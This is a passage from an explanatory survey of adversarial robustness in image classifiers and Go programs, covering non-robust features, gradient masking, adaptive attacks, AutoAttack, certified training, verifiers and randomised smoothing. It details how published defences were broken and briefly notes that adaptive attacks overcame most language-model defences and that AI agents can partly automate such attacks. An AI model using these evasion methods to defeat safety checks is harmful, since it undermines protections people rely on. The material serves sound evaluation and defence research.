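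A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled images classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one, so that every dog might be labelled a frog. A network that learned from what the images visibly showed would then get the test images wrong, but accuracy was still 43.7%. The tiny alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class.

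This would also explain why adversarial examples built against one network often fool another, because both networks would have learned the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues found that transferred attacks most often fooled the network designs that learned most from the relabelled images.

The experiment shows that fragile features exist, but not that every adversarial example uses them. Ilyas and colleagues cite two replies. Gabriel Goh found that a little of the 63.3% accuracy could come from robust features that had leaked into the altered images. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify normal images.

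Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each kind is. For each network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting points. An adversarial example that also changes the answers of those four probably uses a pattern in the data, while one that does not exploits a "bug" in the attacked network. With very small perturbations, a sizeable share of successful attacks on ordinary networks exploited bugs, while attacks with larger perturbations mostly used patterns in the data. When they randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured examples built to fool only one network, that network returned to the right answer about 86% of the time, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time.

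Adversarially trained networks resisted bugs well, but attacks could still manipulate their features once the perturbations were large enough, at around 32/255 on CIFAR-10.

Crawford and colleagues also repeated another of the 2019 experiments. Ilyas and colleagues had altered the training images to keep mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses, and reported that ordinary training on these images gave good robustness. In the repeat, robust accuracy at 8/255 was only 2.0%, against 61.6% for adversarial training. The altered images still contained fragile features. Removing these features from the data before training seems to be very hard, so engineers have to penalise their use during training, which takes more computation.

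### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, because the classes overlap once the attacker has moved the inputs. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether classes of real images overlap in this way. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were about 54/255 apart (0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1), while attacks are usually limited to 8/255. In the other three data sets, images from different classes were also at least three times the attack limit apart, except for a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

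With such a gap, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class would be both accurate and robust. An attacked photograph of a cat is at most 8/255 from the cat class and at least 46/255 from every other class. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods, not from the images themselves.

Their argument proves that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone can find it from 50,000 examples. The proof uses the distance to every possible image of a class, whereas an engineer has only a sample. The lookup-table problem shows that a classifier can exist and still be very hard to learn. Yang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the difficulty is generalisation. Their adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 99.84% on CIFAR-10's training images and 83.51% on the test images. Under attack, the figures were about 93% and 43.51%.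 *Dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, raised the robust accuracy of their best TRADES network from 48.58% to 52.32%, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

Results since then favour their view, because clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 have risen together. The most robust networks are still less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary ones.

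### Regions that nearly fill the space of images

Salvatore and colleagues look at the problem from the side of the network. They define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class as the set of all images to which it gives that class a probability above 90%. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 90%, then repeat with new noise. They measure how widely the samples spread with the *participation ratio*,

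$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the *j*-th of their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in *k* directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is *k*.

This measure gave the figures of about 3,060 for an ordinary network and 10 for real photographs. A second measure, based on each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs.

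If such large regions make networks fragile, more robust networks should have regions of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero to over 70%, and found a clear negative correlation between robust accuracy and dimension. The most robust had a participation ratio of about 250, still far above that of photographs. In these networks, a few of the samples from the classes with the lowest dimension looked like recognisable dogs, horses or deer, but nearly all other samples looked like noise. The correlation also held on ImageNet.

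The correlation does not show that high dimension causes fragility. None of the networks was trained to lower the dimension, so the lower dimension could be a by-product of robustness, or both could result from better training. A stronger test would reduce the dimension directly and see whether robustness rises.

The way the samples were made also helps to produce the correlation. Random noise varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network is so fragile that a tiny change turns noise into a confident "cat", the samples are still nearly pure noise and keep its high participation ratio. A robust network forces the search to travel further, which leaves less of the original noise. Dimension and robust accuracy are therefore partly two measures of the same thing, namely how far an image must move before the network's answer changes. (Salvatore and colleagues did find that distances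 measured from real photographs closely track those measured from noise.)

A high dimension also does not rule out a fair degree of robustness. One network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. The geometry describes what is wrong with fragile networks, but it does not explain why training produces them.

### Would more scale be enough?

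Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far adversarial training could go with larger networks and more images. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images. For images as good as real ones, it is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

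where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. The first two terms shrink with scale, but slowly: doubling *N* or *D* reduces its term by only about 15%. The constant 0.48 remains however large the network and data set become. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight line that converts loss into accuracy, and by that line a loss of 0.48 corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. With images of the quality that their best generator produced, the constant rises to about 0.56, and the limit falls to about 84%.

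The formula predicted the losses of networks trained on two sets of images that were not used to fit it. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at about 90% and estimate that a network would need roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training to match it. That would take 25,000 of 2024's leading chips about 3,000 years.

The slow progress is better established than the ceiling. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations extends the curve to several hundred million times the computation of the largest network Bartoldson and colleagues trained. The ceiling also depends on the type of formula. For one set of generated images, the formula with a constant term puts the lowest possible loss at 0.56, but their simpler fit without the constant predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations. Both fits describe only one family of networks and one training recipe, and a better recipe could follow a different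 curve.

### Images that no longer fit their labels

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified to three people, all members of the research team, and to the language model GPT-4. For each image, each of the four chose one of the ten classes and gave a confidence of low or high. The three people later classified the unaltered versions too.

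The three colleagues' accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. If they had classified all of the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would have been 90.46%, close to the ceiling in the formula. The agreement is suggestive, but three people are a very small sample. The attack was also designed to fool the network, not people, and the figures imply that the colleagues misread more than a tenth of the originals, which are only 32 by 32 pixels.

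Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network. One adversarially altered image of a horse, for example, looks like a dog.

These images weaken the argument from distances between photographs. An attacked photograph of a horse can look like a dog to a person even if its pixels are far from those of every photograph of a dog. The nearest-class classifier of Yang and colleagues would label it a horse, and that answer would be counted as robust although people would disagree with it.

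Invalid images account for a little over a quarter of the network's failures. Excluding them raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and raises the estimated robust accuracy of people to 96.46%.

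## How are claims of robustness tested, and why have so many failed?

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak. *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2020) described ClusTR, which trains a network to give images of the same class similar internal representations and uses no adversarial examples. Under a PGD attack on CIFAR-10, at the usual limit of 8/255, the network did 3% better than adversarially trained networks. RobustBench now lists a larger network trained by the same method, with 91.03% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

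Testers search for changes that fool the model because they can rarely check every allowed change. Croce and colleagues point out that calculating robustness exactly is NP-hard even for very small networks, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

### Gradient masking

If the gradient of the loss is zero or misleading, PGD finds no adversarial example, even when a small change to the input would cause an error. Researchers call this *gradient masking*.

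Suppose a network gives an image scores of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "frog", which convert to a probability of 87% for "cat". Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 doesn't change which score is highest for any image, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But the gap between "cat" and "dog" is now 200, and the probability of "cat" is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1. The gradient of the usual loss is then computed as zero at every pixel, so PGD has no direction to follow.

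Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published network. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean inputs and 79.67% under an attack on the usual loss, but it fell to 41.16% when the attack used a loss that ignores the scale of the scores.

Many early defences appeared robust because they masked gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, all meant to withstand an attacker who knows the whole network. Seven relied on masked gradients. The paper's attacks overcame six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the original threat models.

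One defence turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became six ones followed by four zeros. Small changes to a pixel usually leave the row unchanged, which gives an attacker no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's answer and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported robust accuracy of 80%. Their attack cut that to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

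Another defence resized and padded each image at random, so the gradient for one random draw was unreliable for the next. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many draws as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many draws, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. A third defence used a generative model to clean each image before classifying it. Gradients can shrink to almost nothing over such a long computation. When the attackers used a simple approximation of the cleaning step to calculate gradients, accuracy fell from 46% to 9%.

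The two defences without masked gradients both used adversarial training, and the new attacks did not disprove their claims.

Masking often leaves signs that a tester can look for:

- One large step does more damage than many small ones.
- An attack that cannot see the network's gradients does better than one that can.
- Random sampling finds damaging changes that the gradient search missed.
- A much larger perturbation limit hardly increases the number of errors.
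- Some images survive even with no limit, although the attacker could then replace a cat with a dog.

The pixel-encoding defence showed the second sign before anyone broke it. Images built to fool a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access to the defended network left it at 80%. But a defence can mask its gradients without showing any of the signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise researchers for treating a clean result on these five checks as proof.

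### Attacks designed for one defence

An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence it is used against. By 2020, researchers tested nearly every new defence with what they called an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and overcame all of them. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so we cannot infer from this result what share of all defences would fail, but they reported every defence they had selected.

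One of these defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps from one flat level to another, and the gradient describes only the level that the image is on. In the original tests, which ran attacks for 20 to 40 steps, an adversarially trained network with this defence had a robust accuracy of 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image to smooth out the jumps and ran the attack for 100 steps, which reduced robust accuracy to 0.16%.

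Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. It added random noise to each image and rejected the image if the network's scores shifted too much. Its reported detection rate was 71.4%. The defence relied on flaws in common attacks. PGD tends to produce wrong answers with unusually high confidence, and other common attacks stop just past the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the answer. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, even after noise was added. The defence then detected none of the attacks.

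None of this required new techniques. Designers had often reused an adaptive attack written for an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Five years later, in *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could carry them out. Their agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises, but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger model broke 21% of the research-code defences. These results date from March 2025, and models have become much better at programming since, so the results are a poor guide to what can be automated now.

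### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein wanted a minimum test that needs no tuning for each defence. Their *AutoAttack* runs four attacks:

1. PGD on the usual loss, with a step size that adjusts itself. The search starts with steps of twice the perturbation limit. When too few steps raise the loss, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far.
2. The same search on a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
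3. A search for the smallest change that alters the answer.
4. A random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients, with up to 5,000 tries.

In its basic form, the loss in the second attack is

$$-\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For the scores 5, 3 and 1 it is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so that trick no longer hides the gradient.

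AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. This matters because two attacks might each fool the network on a different half of the images. Measured with either attack alone, robust accuracy would be 50%, when the true figure is zero.

These results, in per cent, are for four CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested with a perturbation limit of about 8/255. "Neural level sets" is the network whose gradients vanished.

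| Defence | Clean | PGD, usual loss | PGD, new loss | Smallest change | Random search | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
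| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

The four attacks give similar results on the adversarially trained network and very different results on the others. The search for the smallest change did not fool k-Winners-Take-All on any image, while the random search cut its accuracy to 20.44%. Across 49 networks from published work, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight of those.

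Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around AutoAttack. Because AutoAttack is unreliable on some kinds of defence, they exclude networks that have generally zero gradients, use randomness, or run an optimisation each time they classify an image. AutoAttack also prints a warning if the random search lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, since that is a sign of gradient masking.

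k-Winners-Take-All prompted this warning. When the RobustBench team ran the random search from 30 starting points instead of one, its robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The leaderboard shows both the AutoAttack score and the lowest score that anyone has reported to it. For another entry, which added a new block to an existing robust network, RobustBench gives 71.28% under AutoAttack. The existing network scores 66.56%, so the block seemed to help. But adversarial images built against the existing network also fooled the new one, and brought it down to 64.20%.

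Designers can also tune their defences to a fixed test such as AutoAttack, even unintentionally. A defence that scores well on it is therefore worth testing with an adaptive attack too.

### Go programs

Robustness seems easier to achieve in the board game Go, because an attacker can make only legal moves, the best programs are far stronger than any person, and they train to beat a hostile opponent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this with KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program, which learns by playing against itself. KataGo searches ahead before each move. The amount of search is measured in *visits*, and about 64 are enough for superhuman play.

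Researchers had earlier trained an attacking program that won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, even though the attacker loses to human amateurs. The attacker leads KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captures the whole ring. A person can easily prevent this by capturing the small group first.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences by training new attackers against each one. The attackers could query the defended program's network but not see its parameters. Each attacker played many games against a fixed copy of the program and learned from its own moves.

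The first defence was already part of KataGo. From December 2022, its developer set a small share of its training games to start from positions based on the ring attack, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a per cent. The original attack stopped working, but new attackers found other ring attacks that worked. One attacker found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

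For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo. The third defence used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's older network design, in case that design caused the vulnerability.

| Defence | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training computation, relative to defender's |
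|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Added positions (December 2023) | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions (May 2024) | New ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Added positions (May 2024) | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
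| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(The last percentage is high because the vision transformer had comparatively little training.)

The repeated rounds did help. With enough search, each new version of KataGo beat the attacker it had trained against, usually in more than 95% of games, and it also beat all the earlier attackers. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Training that attacker took the equivalent of 1,401 days on a single graphics chip, which is a small amount of computing only in comparison with KataGo's own training. But the defended version lost 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo it had started from, so it had given up some ordinary playing strength.

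The defended programs did not learn to handle rings in general. To a person, the new rings differ only slightly from the old ones and are just as easy to deal with, but KataGo had to learn each variation separately. The vision transformer had the same weakness, and even lost 2.5% of its games at 512 visits to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing only against itself gives a program too little variety in training. Training against many more attacks might work, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender.

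Language-model defences have a similar record. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks had overcome most of the 12 defences they examined.

### What a low failure rate means

Developers often report how often a single attack succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

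$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 0.05% (one in 2,000) chance of success, an attacker has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and about a 99% chance in 10,000.

Repeated attempts to fool a defence are close to independent when the defence makes fresh random choices each time. One of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested did this, and it misclassified even unaltered images 5 to 10% of the time. An attacker could send the same image repeatedly. At a 5% error rate, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one error.

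Attempts are not independent if the outcome depends mainly on the target. An average success rate of 0.05% could mean that attacks always succeed on one target in 2,000 and never on the others. A thousand attempts on one randomly chosen target would then be no more likely to succeed than a single attempt. Attempts are also not independent if the attacker learns from each failure, in which case the formula can badly understate the danger.

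A test with no failures at all does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who made another 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the limit to 0.05%, a tester needs about 6,000 trials without a failure.

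The 3/*n* rule applies only to the distribution that the trials came from. Suppose a tester tries a million random changes to a CIFAR-10 image, within the limit of 8/255, and none of them fools the network. By the rule, at most about three in a million of the allowed changes would fool it. But there are so many allowed changes that the number that fool it could still have 3,775 digits, and an attacker who follows the gradient does not choose at random.

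### A checklist for robustness claims

- **Threat model.** What may the attacker change, know and try? Athalye and colleagues argue that a believable threat model at least lets the attacker know the network's design and training method, and send it inputs.
- **Adaptive attack.** Did someone design an attack for this defence after it was finished? If the defence has changed since, it needs a new attack.
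- **Effort.** Did the testers keep adding steps and restarts until these stopped helping? A defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one is no more robust.
- **Masking.** Does accuracy fall to zero as the perturbation limit grows, and do gradient attacks beat random search?
- **Comparison.** Does the defence do better than plain adversarial training under the same attacks?
- **Number of attempts.** How many trials lie behind the failure rate, what distribution did they come from, and how many attempts will a real attacker get?
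- **Access.** Can outsiders obtain the code and the trained model, and has anyone with no stake in the defence tried to break it?

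## What can be proved about a trained model?

A proof of robustness, unlike a search, covers the whole perturbation set *S*. For a classifier that gives each class a score, it has to show that the correct class *y* keeps the highest score whatever the attacker does:

$$\min_{\delta\in S}\;\min_{j\neq y}\;\big[f_y(x+\delta)-f_j(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

Any margin an attack finds is only an upper limit on this minimum, but a proof needs a lower limit above zero. Researchers calculate such limits layer by layer, split the problem into cases when the limits are too loose, or add random noise to the input and work with the resulting probabilities.

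### Pushing an interval through the network

*Interval bound propagation* starts with the range of values that each pixel may take. From these it calculates a range for every number in the next layer, and so on up to the scores. Most layers begin with weighted sums. If the inputs have midpoints μ and can move by *r* in either direction, the sums have

$$\mu' = W\mu + b \qquad\qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

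where *W* holds the weights, |*W*| the same weights without their signs, and *b* some constants. Many networks then apply a *ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Its output never falls as its input rises, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range. The calculation costs about as much as running the network twice, according to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019).

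The range is exact for a single weighted sum. The linear classifier in the earlier worked example has a range of 0.8 ± 0.3 × 3, and the attacker achieved the lowest score in that range, −0.1.

With more layers the ranges become too wide, because the method treats numbers as independent even when they come from the same pixel. Take a tiny network that computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x) + 0.1$$

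The network ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) + 0.1 always outputs 0.1. Suppose that the correct output is positive and *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Each ReLU also lies between 0.4 and 0.6, but the interval method bounds them separately, as if the first could be 0.4 while the second is 0.6. This gives a lower bound of 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.1, so the proof fails even though the network is robust.

A tighter method called *CROWN* bounds each neuron by linear formulas in the input instead of by plain numbers. Between 0.4 and 0.6, ReLU(*x*) is simply *x*, so the two terms cancel and the bound is exactly 0.1. If the range includes zero, CROWN encloses the bend of the ReLU between two straight lines. For *x* between −0.2 and 0.6, the upper line is 0.75*x* + 0.15, and the lower line can be α*x* for any α from 0 to 1. The output is then at least

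$$\alpha x - (0.75x + 0.15) + 0.1$$

The best choice, α = 0.75, gives a lower bound of −0.05, compared with −0.5 from plain intervals. CROWN's bound is much closer to the true minimum but still fails to prove that the output is positive.

### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Adversarial training reduces only a lower bound on the worst loss, whereas *certified training* reduces an upper bound calculated from the intervals. When the upper bound is small, the worst loss must be small too.

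Intervals are usually far too loose for networks trained in the ordinary way. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that training a network on the interval loss makes the intervals tight. Training has to start with mostly the ordinary loss and a small perturbation limit, and it is sensitive to how quickly both change.

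Certified training greatly reduces accuracy. One certified network on RobustBench classifies 44.73% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. At the usual limit of 8/255, its robust accuracy is 32.64% under AutoAttack and its certified accuracy is 32.24%, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between those two figures. The best adversarially trained network on the leaderboard is more than twice as accurate on both clean and attacked images, but its robustness has not been proved. The formula for *r*′ suggests a reason for the loss of accuracy: large weights widen the intervals, so certified training keeps weights small, which limits what the network can learn.

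Newer methods combine proof and search. SABR uses PGD to find a damaging point, then propagates only a small box around that point through the network. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted sum of the interval loss and the adversarial loss. These mixed losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a separate program, a *verifier*, has to certify the finished network.

The table gives results for six MTL-IBP networks from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images. "Undecided" is the share of test images for which the verifier had no answer after 1,000 seconds.

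| Images and limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

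Undecided images count as uncertified. The wide network at 2/255 could therefore have a true worst-case accuracy anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%.

At 8/255, certified accuracy is only about three points higher than that of the 2020 RobustBench network, though clean accuracy is 12 points higher. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned old and new methods equally carefully and concluded that progress at this limit has stalled. Plain interval training from 2018 was still among the best choices for higher clean accuracy. At 2/255, the newer methods were clearly better.

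Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly choose their training settings based on results on the test images. Choosing settings on separate images instead always gave worse results. Each proof still holds for its own test image, but the published percentages are too high for new images. The same is probably true of the table above, since its networks come from the same line of work.

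### Splitting the problem into cases

Given enough time, a *complete* verifier finds either a proof of the property or a *counterexample*, which is an allowed input that breaks it. It can do this because each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. Once the verifier fixes the state of every ReLU, the network is linear and the worst case is easy to calculate. But 50 neurons that could each be on or off have more than 10¹⁵ combinations of states.

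Exact verification is NP-hard because logic puzzles can be turned into verification problems. Suppose the inputs *a*, *b* and *c* are 0 for false and 1 for true. The neuron ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) gives 1 if the statement "*a* or *b* or not *c*" is false, and 0 if it is true. A network can include one such neuron for each statement, add up their outputs, and use a few more neurons to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Proving that the total never reaches zero is then the same as proving that the statements can't all be true at once. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, and no known algorithm can do that.

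Many actual networks are easier to verify than the worst case, and *branch and bound* takes advantage of this. The verifier first calculates bounds that are quick to compute, such as CROWN's. If they are inconclusive, it splits the problem in two, for instance into the cases where one ReLU is on and where it is off, and calculates new bounds for each. It then keeps splitting only the cases that are still undecided. In the small example with *x* between −0.2 and 0.6, one split at zero is enough to finish the proof. Both ReLUs give 0 below zero and *x* above it, and the lower bound is 0.1 in both cases.

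The yearly competition VNN-COMP tests how much verification programs can prove about neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN won. This program combines branch and bound with CROWN-style bounds computed on graphics chips. It won again in 2026, when it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows its results on some of them.

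| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ImageNet classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
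| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems let the attacker change only a single pixel, while the vision transformers are small and have a limit of 1/255 but are still hard, because their layers multiply numbers that all depend on the input, which is harder to bound than a ReLU. The designers of the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer problems left out images that plain CROWN could already verify, so the results understate how many images are provable. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has since provided tighter bounds for transformers, with a larger advantage in deeper networks.

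Memory is another limit, because standard verification programs need all the weights and bound coefficients on one graphics chip. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts methods used to train large models to spread this data over several chips.

Verifiers can also contain bugs. In 2026, eight of the 13 competing tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and another leading tool gave 94. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any other tool, but nobody knows a counterexample to any of them that could expose a false proof. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no incorrect answers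 and settled 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

A subtler problem is that many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the numbers when they run it, so a margin very close to zero can change sign from one machine to another.

### Proof by random noise

Intervals and case splits have to follow every step inside a network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, needed only its answers. Their method, *randomised smoothing*, turns a base classifier *f* into a new classifier *g* that returns whichever class *f* gives most often when random noise covers the image:

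$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for each pixel value, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train *f* on noisy images with their original labels, so that it learns to see through the noise.
2. Run 100 noisy copies of the image through *f* and note the most common answer.
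3. Run 100,000 more copies, count how often that answer appears, and calculate a lower limit *p* on its true probability, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If *p* is above one half, return the answer together with a certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. The answer of *g* stays the same for every change whose overall length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, is less than *R*. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

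To see why, think of the noisy copies as a cloud of points around the image. An attacker who changes the image by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. If *f* answers "cat" on 90% of the original cloud, how small could that share become after the move? The worst possible *f* has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, with the "cat" region behind it. An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics shows that no other shape loses more. With this boundary, the share of "cat" answers after the move is

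$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{|\delta|}{\sigma}\right)$$

A change of length 0.3 leaves at least 75% of the cloud on the "cat" side. At 0.64, the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary and the share drops to half. The same flat boundary shows that nobody can prove a larger radius from *p* alone.

The argument holds for any *f*, so it works for a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, with 67% clean accuracy, and 12% at a radius of 3, with 44% clean accuracy. At the time, no other certified method could handle full-size ImageNet images.

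Each certificate took 110 seconds and has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. An ordinary prediction needs only 100 noisy copies and 0.15 seconds, but with so few copies the classifier abstained on 12% of images. An attacker may also be able to make it abstain with a change inside the certified radius.

### Why smoothing covers so little per pixel

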